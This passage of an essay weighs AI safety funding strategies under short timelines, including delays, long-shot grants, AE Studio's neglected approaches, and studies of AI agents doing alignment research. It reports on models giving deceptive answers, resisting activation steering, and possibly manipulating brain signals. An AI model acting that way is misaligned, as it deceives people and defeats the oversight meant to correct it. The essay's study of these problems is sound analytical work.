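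For work aimed at improving the future after a takeover is avoided, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour focusing on longer timelines, such as 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has more time to prepare.

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Ord, disagreed about where most people should focus. He argued that short timelines are not only neglected but also riskier, which generally leaves more risk for safety work to reduce. They are also easier to plan for, because less will have changed by the time AI arrives. He added that work aimed at short timelines transfers fairly well to long ones, while work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well to short ones. He was most sympathetic to the counterargument about improving the future after takeover has been avoided, but it didn't persuade him.

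The claim about transfer is important, but nobody has tested it. MacAskill and Taylor accept part of it, since urgent research builds a community that can work on other problems later. But Ord points out that large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote, and that the leading companies and core technologies could be different again by 2035. A monitor designed for the models of 2027 may be useless by then, even if the people who built it can still contribute.

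Suppose that a quick project does 1 unit of good if the deadline is early and half as much if it is late, while a slow project does nothing in the early case. With even odds, the slow project is better if it does more than 1.5 units in the late case. If none of the quick project's value transferred to the late case, the slow project would only need to do more than 1 unit. Transfer therefore makes the quick project more attractive, but a slow project that is several times better would still be the better choice.

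Another commenter doubted that urgent work does so little harm if timelines turn out to be long. The commenter wrote that AI companies also use short timelines to justify advancing the technology they say they want to make safe.

### Choosing a plan for each timeline

Ryan Kidd, who has helped run the MATS training programme for safety researchers, saw many newcomers to AI safety adopt short timelines and immediately drop everything for research that might pay off if AI comes soon. He thought many of them might lack the experience to achieve much in that time. He suggested that they write down how likely they think artificial general intelligence is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, then write the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date and estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe. They would multiply each estimate by the probability of its date, choose the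 plan with the highest result, and revise it as they learn more.

The exercise makes people consider leverage as well as probability, and it stops them from planning only for their median date. Its weakness is that people write each plan as if they were certain of the date. One commenter pointed out that someone who is certain sees no value in learning more about the date, so none of the plans will include gathering evidence on timelines.

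Listing the best plan for each possible date can also miss the plan that is best overall. Suppose one plan does 10 units of good if AI comes early and none if it comes late, a second does the reverse, and a third does 7 either way. With even odds, the first two are worth 5 each and the third is worth 7, but the third would be left off the list because it isn't the best plan for any date. Funders need such a plan less than individuals do, because they can divide their money between the first two. But they should still look for one, because dividing the money would do only 5 units of good on average.

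Delaney suggests a simpler rule: act on roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline, somewhat before the median. On Greenblatt's forecasts for automated research, that falls around March 2029, after two annual rounds. The threshold for a trial would then be 33%, compared with 20% at Greenblatt's median date. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and accepts that, in theory, people should weigh every timeline. The rule may be good enough for deciding what to work on this year, but any single date is a poor guide to whether to try something new, because it leaves out the longer timelines, in which a success would be used the longest.

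People also disagree about which timelines the field is preparing for. Ord wants governments and academics to prepare much more for early AI, but thinks that specialists in AI risk already focus heavily on it and may be betting on it. Michael Dickens replied that they are hedging badly. He wrote that research on problems other than alignment often assumes long timelines and almost never considers how to solve those problems if time is short. He also wants more work on making timelines longer.

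### Grants that buy time

A funder can also try to extend its horizon by paying for campaigns, policy research or negotiations intended to slow AI development. *Enough about AI timelines* recommends advocacy for a pause partly because the demand makes sense whether AI is arriving quickly or slowly. Such grants also help everyone else in the field. If a hundred funders each produce 0.5 units of good per round, an extra year is worth 50 units.

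Delays differ greatly in how much time they add. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies should slow down but that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, since the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. For the hundred funders, two and a half days are worth about 0.34 units, which is less than one funder produces in a year. The six weeks may still have helped Anthropic improve its security and alignment, which was the delay's stated purpose.

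Waiting periods look better. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if it kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei would like legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's median estimates for that rule are a delay of about two months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work, generously assuming that it takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. His estimates come from the AI Futures Project's own model, and he stresses that they are very uncertain.

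Two months are worth about 8 units to the hundred funders. A funder who gives up 0.5 units of proven work to campaign for the longer waiting period breaks even if the grant raises the chance of adoption by 6 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from one grant out of a hundred, but not absurd for a small, well-connected policy group.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed a far longer delay in July. It wants to put off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. If the deadline would otherwise come at the end of 2028, this would add twelve annual rounds, worth 600 units to the hundred funders. The same grant would then break even if it raised the chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody can estimate a change that small, so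 the calculation can justify almost any campaign that is not actively harmful.

Some campaigns might be harmful. Amodei objects that a pause could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and agrees that the American lead over China is much shorter, so he wants an international agreement. MacAskill and Taylor also point out that a longer wait for superintelligence means more years of exposure to engineered pandemics and great-power war. The 600 units also depend on safety work staying as productive for twelve years as it is now. If returns diminish, the later years would be worth less, unless funders have found new directions by then.

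A long delay would make those new directions much more worth trying. With 14 rounds left instead of 2, the threshold for a trial falls from 33% to 7%. Even a 10% chance of an agreement to delay lowers it to 24%. But governments would announce such an agreement, so funders could wait and start many of the trials then. That option raises the threshold for starting one now to 31%, and the main candidates for immediate funding are the slow projects that would need most of the extra years.

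## High-variance bets on neglected ideas

Most of the calculations so far have ranked grants by average payoff. That ranking can be wrong if safety work fails unless it reaches some minimum standard before the deadline. A funder that expects to fall short may then do better with a grant whose results are worse on average but vary more.

If success takes 4 units of progress and there is time for only one more grant, a bold grant can be the better choice even if it produces less on average. Consider a safe grant that produces 2 units on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a bold one that produces 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 3, both normally distributed. The safe grant succeeds only if it beats its average by four standard deviations, which happens about 0.003% of the time, while the bold grant has to beat its average by one, which happens 16% of the time. If success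 takes only 1 unit, the safe grant succeeds 98% of the time and the bold one 50%. The two are equally likely to succeed when success takes 2.2 units.

The deadline matters because safe progress adds up. If there is time for two grants, two safe ones reach 4 units half the time, and two bold ones do so 32% of the time. If there is time for three, three safe grants reach 4 units 99% of the time, and three bold ones 42%. So a funder can be right to prefer safe grants when there is time for three and a bold grant when there is time for only one.

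This argument favors high-variance grants but not exploration, because the funder already knows both grants' odds and will never make another grant, so it can't use anything it learns. The argument supports long shots like the lobbying campaign from the first section, which has a one-in-twenty chance of getting a bill passed, even though the funder would learn almost nothing from it. It doesn't support the untested monitor, which is a new direction but whose plausible results vary very little.

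### Bold play

The theory comes from gambling. As *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* recounts, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who needs to reach a fixed sum and has a less than even chance of winning each bet. In 1965 they proved that the best strategy is "bold play", always staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

A gambler has $100, needs $200 and bets on red at an American roulette wheel, where red wins on 18 of 38 spins. Staking the whole $100 succeeds 47% of the time. Betting $10 at a time succeeds 26% of the time, and betting $1 at a time succeeds about 0.003% of the time. Smaller bets do worse because the casino keeps, on average, about five cents of every dollar staked, and a gambler who makes small bets has to stake far more in total.

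In a favourable game, small bets are best if there is no time limit. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) gives the example of a gambler who wins 60% of bets and again wants to turn $100 into $200. Staking everything at once succeeds only 60% of the time, whereas $1 bets almost never fail but take about 500 rounds on average. With only one or two bets left, the gambler can't do better than the 60% chance from staking everything. With three, staking $50 first raises the chance to 65%. A near deadline can therefore justify large bets even when the odds are good and small bets would almost certainly succeed with more time.

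Dubins later showed that even in unfavourable games, bold play may not be best if the chance of winning depends on how much money the gambler has.

### Hungry animals

Biologists have looked for the same pattern in foraging. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, this research began with experiments by Thomas Caraco and colleagues on yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. The birds chose between a feeder that always gave the same number of seeds and one that varied around the same average. Well-fed birds preferred the steady feeder, while underfed birds preferred the variable one. Under the energy-budget rule, underfed birds take the risk because an average meal won't keep them alive overnight, but an unusually large one might.

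The rule has held up badly as a general description of animal behaviour. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* says that a large literature supports it only weakly. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, mice deprived of food or water avoided risk more than satisfied ones, the opposite of what the rule predicts. The results of *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* partly fit the rule. Rats avoided variable food patches when the next patch was close. When it was far away, which made food harder to get, they were indifferent to the risk but did not prefer it.

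*Risk-sensitive foraging does not explain condition-dependent choices in settling reef fish larvae* reports that more sophisticated versions fit the data better. One of them predicts that animals in a desperate state become indifferent to risk again. The same happens in the funding example. If success took 13 units, the bold grant would have the same 0.003% chance that the safe grant had when success took 4, so a funder would gain almost nothing by choosing it. This doesn't establish what funders ought to do, but the argument for long shots applies only when the situation is bad but not quite hopeless, which is a narrower range than it might seem.

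### Playing to your outs

Players of the card game Magic: The Gathering have a version of this argument, called "playing to your outs." Wizards of the Coast's *Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015) defines an "out" as a card or situation that a losing player needs to win. Playing to your outs means choosing each move as if one of them will turn up, since the game is lost otherwise. *Down by 30*, which was written with AI alignment in mind, applies similar reasoning to sports teams that are far behind.

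In AI safety, the phrase "playing to your outs" came up in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks humanity has almost no chance of surviving advanced AI. In 2022 he proposed "death with dignity" as a motto. Some readers found this discouraging and preferred to talk about outs, the remaining ways to win. They argued that if humanity survives, someone will probably have found an out and played to it. On this view, people should concentrate on the worlds in which success is possible and ignore the rest.

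That advice favours long shots less than it appears to, because ordinary work may be enough if the problem is easy. Suppose the funder thinks success takes either 4 units or 1. The safe grant is better as long as there is more than a 25% chance that 1 unit is enough, so even a funder who is 70% sure that success takes 4 units should choose it.

A commenter in the discussion *Okay, but isn’t “playing to your outs” encouraging people to do crazy…* says that Yudkowsky himself opposed this way of thinking. He measures progress in log-odds, a scale on which every doubling of the odds counts equally, and he distrusts plans that look good only if some assumption holds. Such plans tend to do damage when the assumption is false, especially if different groups bet on different assumptions.

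For example, suppose humanity has a 5% chance of survival. A drastic plan would raise it to 30% if its author's assumption is right and lower it to 1% otherwise. The author thinks the assumption has a 20% chance of being right, which gives an average of 6.8%, so the plan looks worthwhile. If the true chance is 10%, the average is 3.9% and the plan does harm. On the log-odds scale, the plan looks harmful even with the author's figure, because it has a 20% chance of multiplying the odds of survival by about eight and an 80% chance of dividing them by about five. That scale is too cautious for someone whose estimates are sound, because only the probability of survival matters in the end. It is attractive because people often overestimate the chance that their assumptions are right.

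Several commenters raised the related objection that a card player knows which cards are left in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways AI could turn out well. People who believe they have only one option left may wreck others they hadn't noticed. The defender of outs accepted the warning about dangerous plans, but thought the larger problem was that too few people were trying to find good ones. One critic preferred work that helps in many situations, comparing it to tidying up a program when you don't know where the bugs are.

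### When a few ideas carry most of the value

Long shots can be worth funding even without a minimum standard if a few of them are worth more than all the others combined. A distribution of results is "fat-tailed" when extreme results are much more common than in a bell curve.

*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) examines how a company should test ideas for improving its product when it can test them on only a limited number of users. An A/B test shows the new version to some users and the old version to others. The company can run a few large tests, which can detect small improvements, or many small tests, which cover more ideas but reliably detect only large improvements.

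The best choice depends on the tail coefficient α. For large x, the chance that an idea is worth more than x is proportional to 1/x^α, so a lower α means more extreme results. The random error in a test with n users is proportional to 1/√n, and a test reliably detects only ideas worth several times the error. The total value of all ideas above a cutoff c is proportional to 1/c^(α−1). Since the cutoff shrinks as 1/√n, the value of a test grows as n^((α−1)/2).

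If α is below 3, that exponent is below 1, so doubling the size of a test less than doubles its value, and the company should spread its users over more ideas. If α is above 3, a few large tests are better, because a small test seldom changes the company's decision and is nearly worthless. For a fixed total number of users, running twice as many tests at half the size multiplies the total value by 2^((3−α)/2), at least while the tests remain small. This factor is 1.9 if α is 1.15, 1.4 if α is 2, and 0.7 if α is 4.

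In *A/B Testing* (2018), an early draft, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues estimated α from 1,466 tests on Microsoft's search engine Bing, with an average of about 20 million users each. For the main measure, how often users found what they were looking for, α was 1.15. The average idea would have made Bing slightly worse. A test with 1 million users would have captured 75% of the value of one with 20 million, and running 20% more tests on the same total number of users would have increased the gains by 18.5%. According to *The inequality of A/B testing*, a newsletter post about a later version of the paper, the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains.

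For two measures of users' long-term engagement, α was about 4, which favours a few large tests. Bing's engineers consider these measures more important, but ideas seldom change them enough for a test to detect. Safety funders have a similar problem, because a quick test on a small model may be a poor guide to the outcomes they care about most.

Nobody has estimated α for safety research, and Azevedo and colleagues warn against extrapolating from Bing even to newer software products. Their model also assumes that the company can adopt the winning ideas after testing them. Many small grants therefore need a later round that gives the successful projects more funding, as the parallel trials described earlier do. Without that round, fat tails can still make a long shot worth funding, but only if its own expected result justifies the grant.

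### AE Studio's neglected approaches

The fullest case for funding many unlikely ideas in AI safety comes from AE Studio, a software consultancy that put its profits into brain-computer interfaces. In December 2023, when it had about 150 staff, it announced that shortening timelines had led it to expand its research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue what people want. It argued that researchers had explored only a small part of the possible approaches and might have settled too early on a few. It proposed taking "many shots on goal" and gave ten examples, including copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy, using brain-computer interfaces to make human researchers more capable, and lobbying governments to fund alignment research.

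AE Studio still argues that any single neglected approach will probably come to nothing, but that a funder who backs enough of them has much better odds of a success. The argument depends heavily on each approach's chance of working. If fifty independent approaches each have a 2% chance, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will work. If each has a 0.2% chance, that falls to about 10%, and nobody can reliably tell a 2% idea from a 0.2% one in advance. AE Studio adds that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve the problem in time. That is a reason to want better methods, but it doesn't show that the neglected ideas are better.

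Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the equivalent of about 15 full-time people work on this agenda. The results they had published by late 2026 are interesting but modest.

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method based on an idea from empathy research. The method trains language models to have similar internal activity when reasoning about another person and about themselves. In the main test, a burglar asks the model which room holds a valuable object that the model also wants to steal. Training reduced deceptive answers from 74% to 17% in a model with 7 billion parameters, from 100% to 9% in one with 27 billion and from 100% to 3% in one with 78 billion. Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect.

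The method also took little compute. Training all three models five times each took about 65 minutes on one processor. But the training prompts closely resembled the test. In a different scenario about a treasure hunt, the smallest model still deceived almost every time, although the two larger ones stopped completely. None of these tests involved a model with a hidden goal of its own, which is the case that worries safety researchers most.

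*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) dealt with misuse by people. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to a neural network for each kind of dangerous knowledge. During training, it directs much of what the model learns from virology papers, for example, into the virology module. A developer could then switch the module off for the public and leave it on for vetted laboratories. Switching a module off worked about as well as never training on the material, and GRAM needed one training run instead of five. The knowledge was also harder to restore than after methods that try to erase it from a finished model.

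GRAM has two authors who work at Anthropic, so the approach has at least reached people at a leading developer. The largest model GRAM tested had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Its simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens (word fragments) of text to restore the knowledge with.

A third project found a possible obstacle to safety work. Researchers sometimes "steer" a model by altering its internal activity as it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used steering to push models off topic. In 3.8% of cases, a 70-billion-parameter model openly corrected itself and returned to the subject while the steering continued. Such resistance could protect a model from attackers, but it could also defeat steering meant to make the model safer.

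None of this amounts to a big win so far. Three years without one is weak evidence against the strategy, because if ten ideas each had an independent 5% chance of success, all ten would fail about 60% of the time. Good and bad long-shot strategies look much the same for years, which makes it hard for funders to hold anyone to account.

### How much variance is worth

Safety work may reduce risk gradually, without any minimum standard. Even if there is a standard, nobody knows what it is. A funder can model both possibilities by treating 4 units as only a best guess at how much more progress is needed, with its own standard deviation. The more uncertain the guess, the more gradually the chance of success rises with progress.

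| Standard deviation of the guess | Chance of success with no grant | With the safe grant | With the bold grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.003% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 4% | 17% |
| 2 | 2% | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 9% | 26% | 24% |
| 10 | 34% | 42% | 39% |

The safe grant becomes the better choice once the standard deviation exceeds 2.6. The standard deviation reflects uncertainty about everything else that affects the outcome, such as what other funders and AI developers achieve. For someone giving away a million dollars, this uncertainty is far larger than anything the grant could plausibly add, as in the bottom row. In that row, the safe grant raises the chance of success by 7.6 percentage points and the bold one by 4.2, close to the two-to-one ratio of their average results. A small funder should therefore choose grants mostly by their average results. It can still fund a long shot if the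 rare success would be large enough to make the average result better than that of safer work.

A large funder can affect the outcome enough for variance to matter, but spreading its money removes most of the variance. Suppose it divides the bold grant's budget equally among sixteen independent projects of the same kind, each with a sixteenth of the effect. The total still averages 1 unit, but its standard deviation falls from 3 to 0.75. The chance of reaching 4 units falls from 16% to 0.003%, the same as the safe grant's. By itself, the threshold argument therefore favours one large bet over AE Studio's many shots.

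Spreading money across bets can help when the target is less demanding. *Optimizing stakes in simultaneous bets* (2020) considers a gambler who divides a fixed sum among simultaneous bets. If each bet has a two-thirds chance of winning and the gambler needs at least two thirds of the maximum winnings, a single bet reaches the target 67% of the time and three equal bets reach it 74% of the time. If each bet has a three-quarters chance and the gambler needs at least three quarters of the maximum, a single bet is best again.

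AE Studio's strategy makes more sense if developers need only one method that works, so that further successes add little. If ten independent projects each have a 16% chance of producing such a method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 82%. This assumes that a small grant is enough to test each idea. The objection is also weaker if results have fat tails, because a single project can then supply most of the total. If safety research had Bing's α of 1.15, dividing the money among sixteen projects would reduce the chance of an extremely good total by only about a third.

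### Long shots that do harm

In the threshold example, the bold grant has a 37% chance of setting progress back. A funder that would otherwise certainly fail loses nothing by taking that risk, because failing by a wider margin is no worse. But a setback matters to anyone else whose work might have succeeded. Long shots therefore look better than they are to the people who choose them, especially those who have given up on everything else.

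*Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a reply to AE Studio, argued that funders should ask whether solving a problem would help or harm, as well as how large, neglected and solvable it is. It recommended making many bets while limiting how much damage each could do. It raised particular concern about training AI on signals from people's brains, which might encourage an AI to manipulate the signal instead of doing what people want. AE Studio had acknowledged that brain-computer interfaces could make malicious people more capable and show AI systems how to manipulate human thinking. Its search for methods that make models both safer and more capable is also risky because developers might use those methods mainly to go faster.

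Some people have drawn the opposite conclusion from short timelines, especially about campaigns to slow AI development. They argue that if disaster is the default, most changes should be improvements, so funders should worry less about backing a campaign that goes wrong. But disaster could be likely and still far from certain, and a clumsy campaign can make it more likely by turning officials against a careful proposal they would otherwise have accepted.

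Bing's tests were safe partly because the company could discard bad ideas before most users saw them. Some grants allow the same approach. For example, a laboratory can try a new training method on a small model and stop if the model becomes more deceptive. Other grants have results that nobody can take back, such as a published technique for making AI more capable or a public campaign that has made enemies. Short timelines don't make these grants safer, and they leave less time to repair the damage.

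### Whether the neglect is deserved

Many ideas have no funding because competent people considered them and found them poor. Suppose a neglected idea that nobody has examined has a 10% chance of being good, and experts who examine such ideas reject 95% of the bad ones and half of the good ones. An idea that experts have rejected then has about a 5.5% chance of being good. A funder should therefore find out whether anyone has already examined an idea, which may take only a few conversations.

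How much a rejection should count depends on how well experts judge ideas, and at Bing they did so badly. In one area where Azevedo and colleagues had detailed information, about 20% of ideas failed a preliminary screening and never reached a live test. The screening scores predicted live results so poorly that the rejected ideas were probably about as good as the rest. Safety researchers have no record comparable to the thousands of earlier results that Bing's engineers could learn from.

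That comparison weakens the case for deferring to experts who reject an idea, but it doesn't show that outsiders are better judges. Bing could also find out within a few weeks that an idea was bad, whereas a funder who ignores the experts may wait years. AE Studio suggested a more specific reason for neglect: alignment researchers mostly come from mathematics and computer science and may know little about recent neuroscience. A funder can check that explanation, for example by asking neuroscientists who understand AI whether the idea makes sense. If they also reject it, its lack of funding no longer counts in its favour.

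## Unfinished research that AI systems could continue

The fourth premise of the argument for proven work is that results arriving after the deadline are worthless. This is true by definition if the deadline is the point of no return. But many funders set their deadline at the date when AI research becomes automated, and research unfinished by then could still matter because AI systems might finish it.

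Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) defends very slow research on the grounds that AI could continue it. He expects AI able to do alignment research to arrive while there is still time to use its results. People could then direct it to any line of research already clear enough to describe in a prompt, and the better they understand that line, the better they can steer the AI in developing it. Even a hopelessly incomplete research programme therefore has some value as a starting point, because without it people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to pursue.

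Nesov was thinking mainly of decision theory and agent foundations, the largely mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. People might take decades to make such work practical. He thought this defence mattered less for interpretability and control, which could plausibly be useful soon anyway.

His argument holds even if there is no chance of a late deadline. David Manheim strongly agreed with the conclusion, but his reasons do depend on that chance. He thinks superintelligence could arrive long after the first roughly general AI, and that aligning the earlier system wouldn't necessarily make the later one safe. He also thinks people treat their most likely timeline as if it were certain. A funder could accept either argument without the other.

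### A factor of ten

Replying to Nesov, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing for a future AI researcher. But every hour spent on theory is an hour not spent on monitoring existing models or on policy, and he was highly sceptical that the theory would do as much good. He also doubted that current agent foundations research points the right way. If it is flawed, handing it to AI could entrench bad ideas, so people might do better to hand over less guidance of higher quality, perhaps about methods and verification. Finally, he suspected motivated reasoning, because researchers who have invested in theory want it to stay relevant. (People who work on monitoring have the opposite motive, so this is a reason to check the argument but not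 to reject it.)

Segerie didn't explain how he arrived at ten, but a rough calculation gives a similar number. Unfinished research is useful only if somebody sets AI to work on it, the AI finishes in time, and the AI would have done worse without it. If each condition has a 50% chance of being met, given the ones before it, the research keeps an eighth of the value it would have had with unlimited time. At 80% each it keeps about half, and at 30% each about a thirty-seventh.

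With a discount of ten, slow research is worth funding only if it would be more than ten times as valuable as the best alternative given enough time to finish it. Someone who expects today's methods to fail on much more capable AI could believe it would be. To defend a much smaller discount, Nesov would need to show that a partly developed direction changes what AI systems achieve when they do research. Segerie would need to show that these systems would find good directions without it, or that they can't finish the work in time.

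### Problems with a score

The results of experiments in 2026 are most encouraging for failures that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and got a score from a separate evaluator. Each team repeated this for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

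For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, taking up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, because people couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But it is cheap to have agents make many attempts. At about $4 an hour per agent, 48 hours of a team's work costs $960 before computing costs, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time at the study's rate.

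Chen and colleagues also tested Nesov's claim almost directly. They started each of 30 runs from one human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so a human starting idea seems to add very little on problems like these.

All 60 runs began with a survey of published research, so none of those agents worked without human ideas. In a single trial on sycophancy, agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement without the survey, compared with 29% with it. The literature also strongly influenced which methods they chose, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy built on one approach from 2023. That supports Nesov's view that existing research shapes what AI researchers do, and Segerie's fear that it can entrench existing approaches. When a stricter rule forced agents to find more novel methods, the winning method did much better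 in open-ended audits of power-seeking but worse in audits of sycophancy.

The approach also needs an existing benchmark. Some failures don't have one because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, but they could still become dangerous in later models.

### Open-ended questions

Most of the research Nesov wants to save has no numerical score for an AI system to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in credits for using AI models and a separate budget for experiments. The agents did all the engineering and began with hypotheses similar to those of the original authors. But the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

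Both agents explored too little. They started with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave them up within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Both finished with over half of their credits unspent. An agent like this might discard a half-developed theory after one badly designed experiment. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. However, a different model made nearly all the same mistakes when it tried one of the questions.

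The research group Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had described in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a handover much like the one Nesov proposed. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, chose unpublished next steps for 15 papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents received each paper with its code, data and instructions. None of their 135 follow-ups met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the follow-up paper didn't match its own code or the recorded results.

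The zero understates how well the agents did. Missing a single item was enough to fail, and 128 of the follow-ups lacked adequate files or records, while 83 missed the scientific targets. Newer models also did better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and met at least 90% of the scientists' success conditions on four. It also did the grading, which may have raised its scores. On other work, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of these later models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

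Mathematics is an important exception. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) note how quickly AI has been solving extremely complex open problems in the field. A computer can check a formal proof, so a precise conjecture works as well as a benchmark. Agent foundations may therefore be easier to hand over to AI than most safety research, but somebody must first find conjectures whose truth would make AI safer, and that is a large part of the remaining work.

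### Who chooses the direction

Nesov's argument is strongest if AI is bad at choosing directions for itself. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this for AI safety in *TASTE* (August 2026). Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident about both scores and rated one proposal much higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other experienced researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time. No other model tested did clearly better than guessing.

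The gap in accuracy matters more when there are many proposals. Suppose a funder runs a knockout contest among sixteen proposals, one of which is clearly the best. The best proposal must win four comparisons to be chosen. A judge who is right in 77% of comparisons would choose it 35% of the time, and one who is right in 60% would choose it 13% of the time. Choosing at random would pick it 6% of the time.

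Experts aren't very reliable either. Before discussion and filtering, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. The benchmark measures which proposals experts like, and nobody has checked whether those proposals lead to better research.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Hall and Myers found that the newest models design better political science studies than a leading scholar has published, but mostly don't pick better questions. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well models design experiments on a fixed problem. The best model has passed its expert baseline, and performance has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

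*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers in four areas published in 2026. The models could find the directions that a field was working on, but rarely the concrete approaches. This scoring penalises good ideas that no human had, although expert reviewers also gave their lowest ratings to AI proposals that resembled no human paper. If this result holds for AI safety, naming a research direction tells an AI system little that it couldn't find itself, but a worked-out approach could help it a great deal.

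### More trials than people can judge

If AI becomes good at running trials before it becomes good at judging research directions, trials will get cheaper but good judgment will still be scarce. In the earlier example of directions with a 5% chance of working, a trial was worthwhile only if a success would redirect at least 18 times the money spent on the trial. A funder with one unit per round and three rounds left could not justify a trial, because it would have only two units left to redirect. If AI cuts the cost of a trial from 1 unit to 0.1, the required later spending falls from 18 units to 1.8, so those two units are enough.

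But that example assumed that a trial reveals whether the direction works. Suppose instead that AI agents test 100 directions, five of which work, and somebody has to judge the results. A judge who is right 77% of the time approves about four of the good directions and 22 of the bad ones, so only 15% of the approved directions work. With a judge who is right 60% of the time, 7% work. In both cases the funder would do better to ignore the trials and stay with proven work worth 0.5.

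Suppose three people, each independently right 77% of the time, must all approve a direction. Then 66% of the approved directions work, and switching to one is worthwhile. The three would still reject more than half of the good directions. They would also need to read about 134 results between them, even if they dropped each direction at its first rejection. Kirgis and colleagues say that an in-depth review takes an expert days. At two days each, 134 reviews are more than a year's work for one person. (The accuracy figures come from a test of proposals, so they only illustrate the problem.)

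Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that without a reliable filter at the start, AI agents may scale up flawed methods. When failures can be measured, a benchmark provides most of this filtering, but frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving. A funder that expects cheap AI labour should therefore protect its spending on experienced researchers' time and good tests, and be more willing to cut spending on engineering. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* similarly suggested delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering is relatively cheap.

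### How long the handover period might last

Nesov's argument requires a stage when AI is good enough to develop an idea but not yet good enough to find it. Agents may botch the work before that stage, and they won't need humans to start it afterwards. The stage may already be over for measurable failures, since the 30 runs gained nothing from human ideas, but it has hardly begun for open-ended research outside mathematics. If AI's judgment about research directions improved as fast as its design of experiments, the stage might last only a year or so, though the scores on *TASTE* show no such trend.

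The handover of research to AI systems ends at the point of no return in any case. In Greenblatt's forecasts, the median date for fully automated research comes almost four years before the date by which half of the decisions that matter will have been made. This gap is only a crude estimate of the time available. Runaway progress could shrink that time to months, while the slower arrival that MacAskill and Taylor discuss could leave funders years to hire AI researchers.

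Even abundant AI labour can't speed up every experiment. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only when agents work for days at a time, and that researchers will need many long runs to see them reliably. If each experiment takes a week and depends on the one before, researchers can run only 52 in a year, however many agents they have. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

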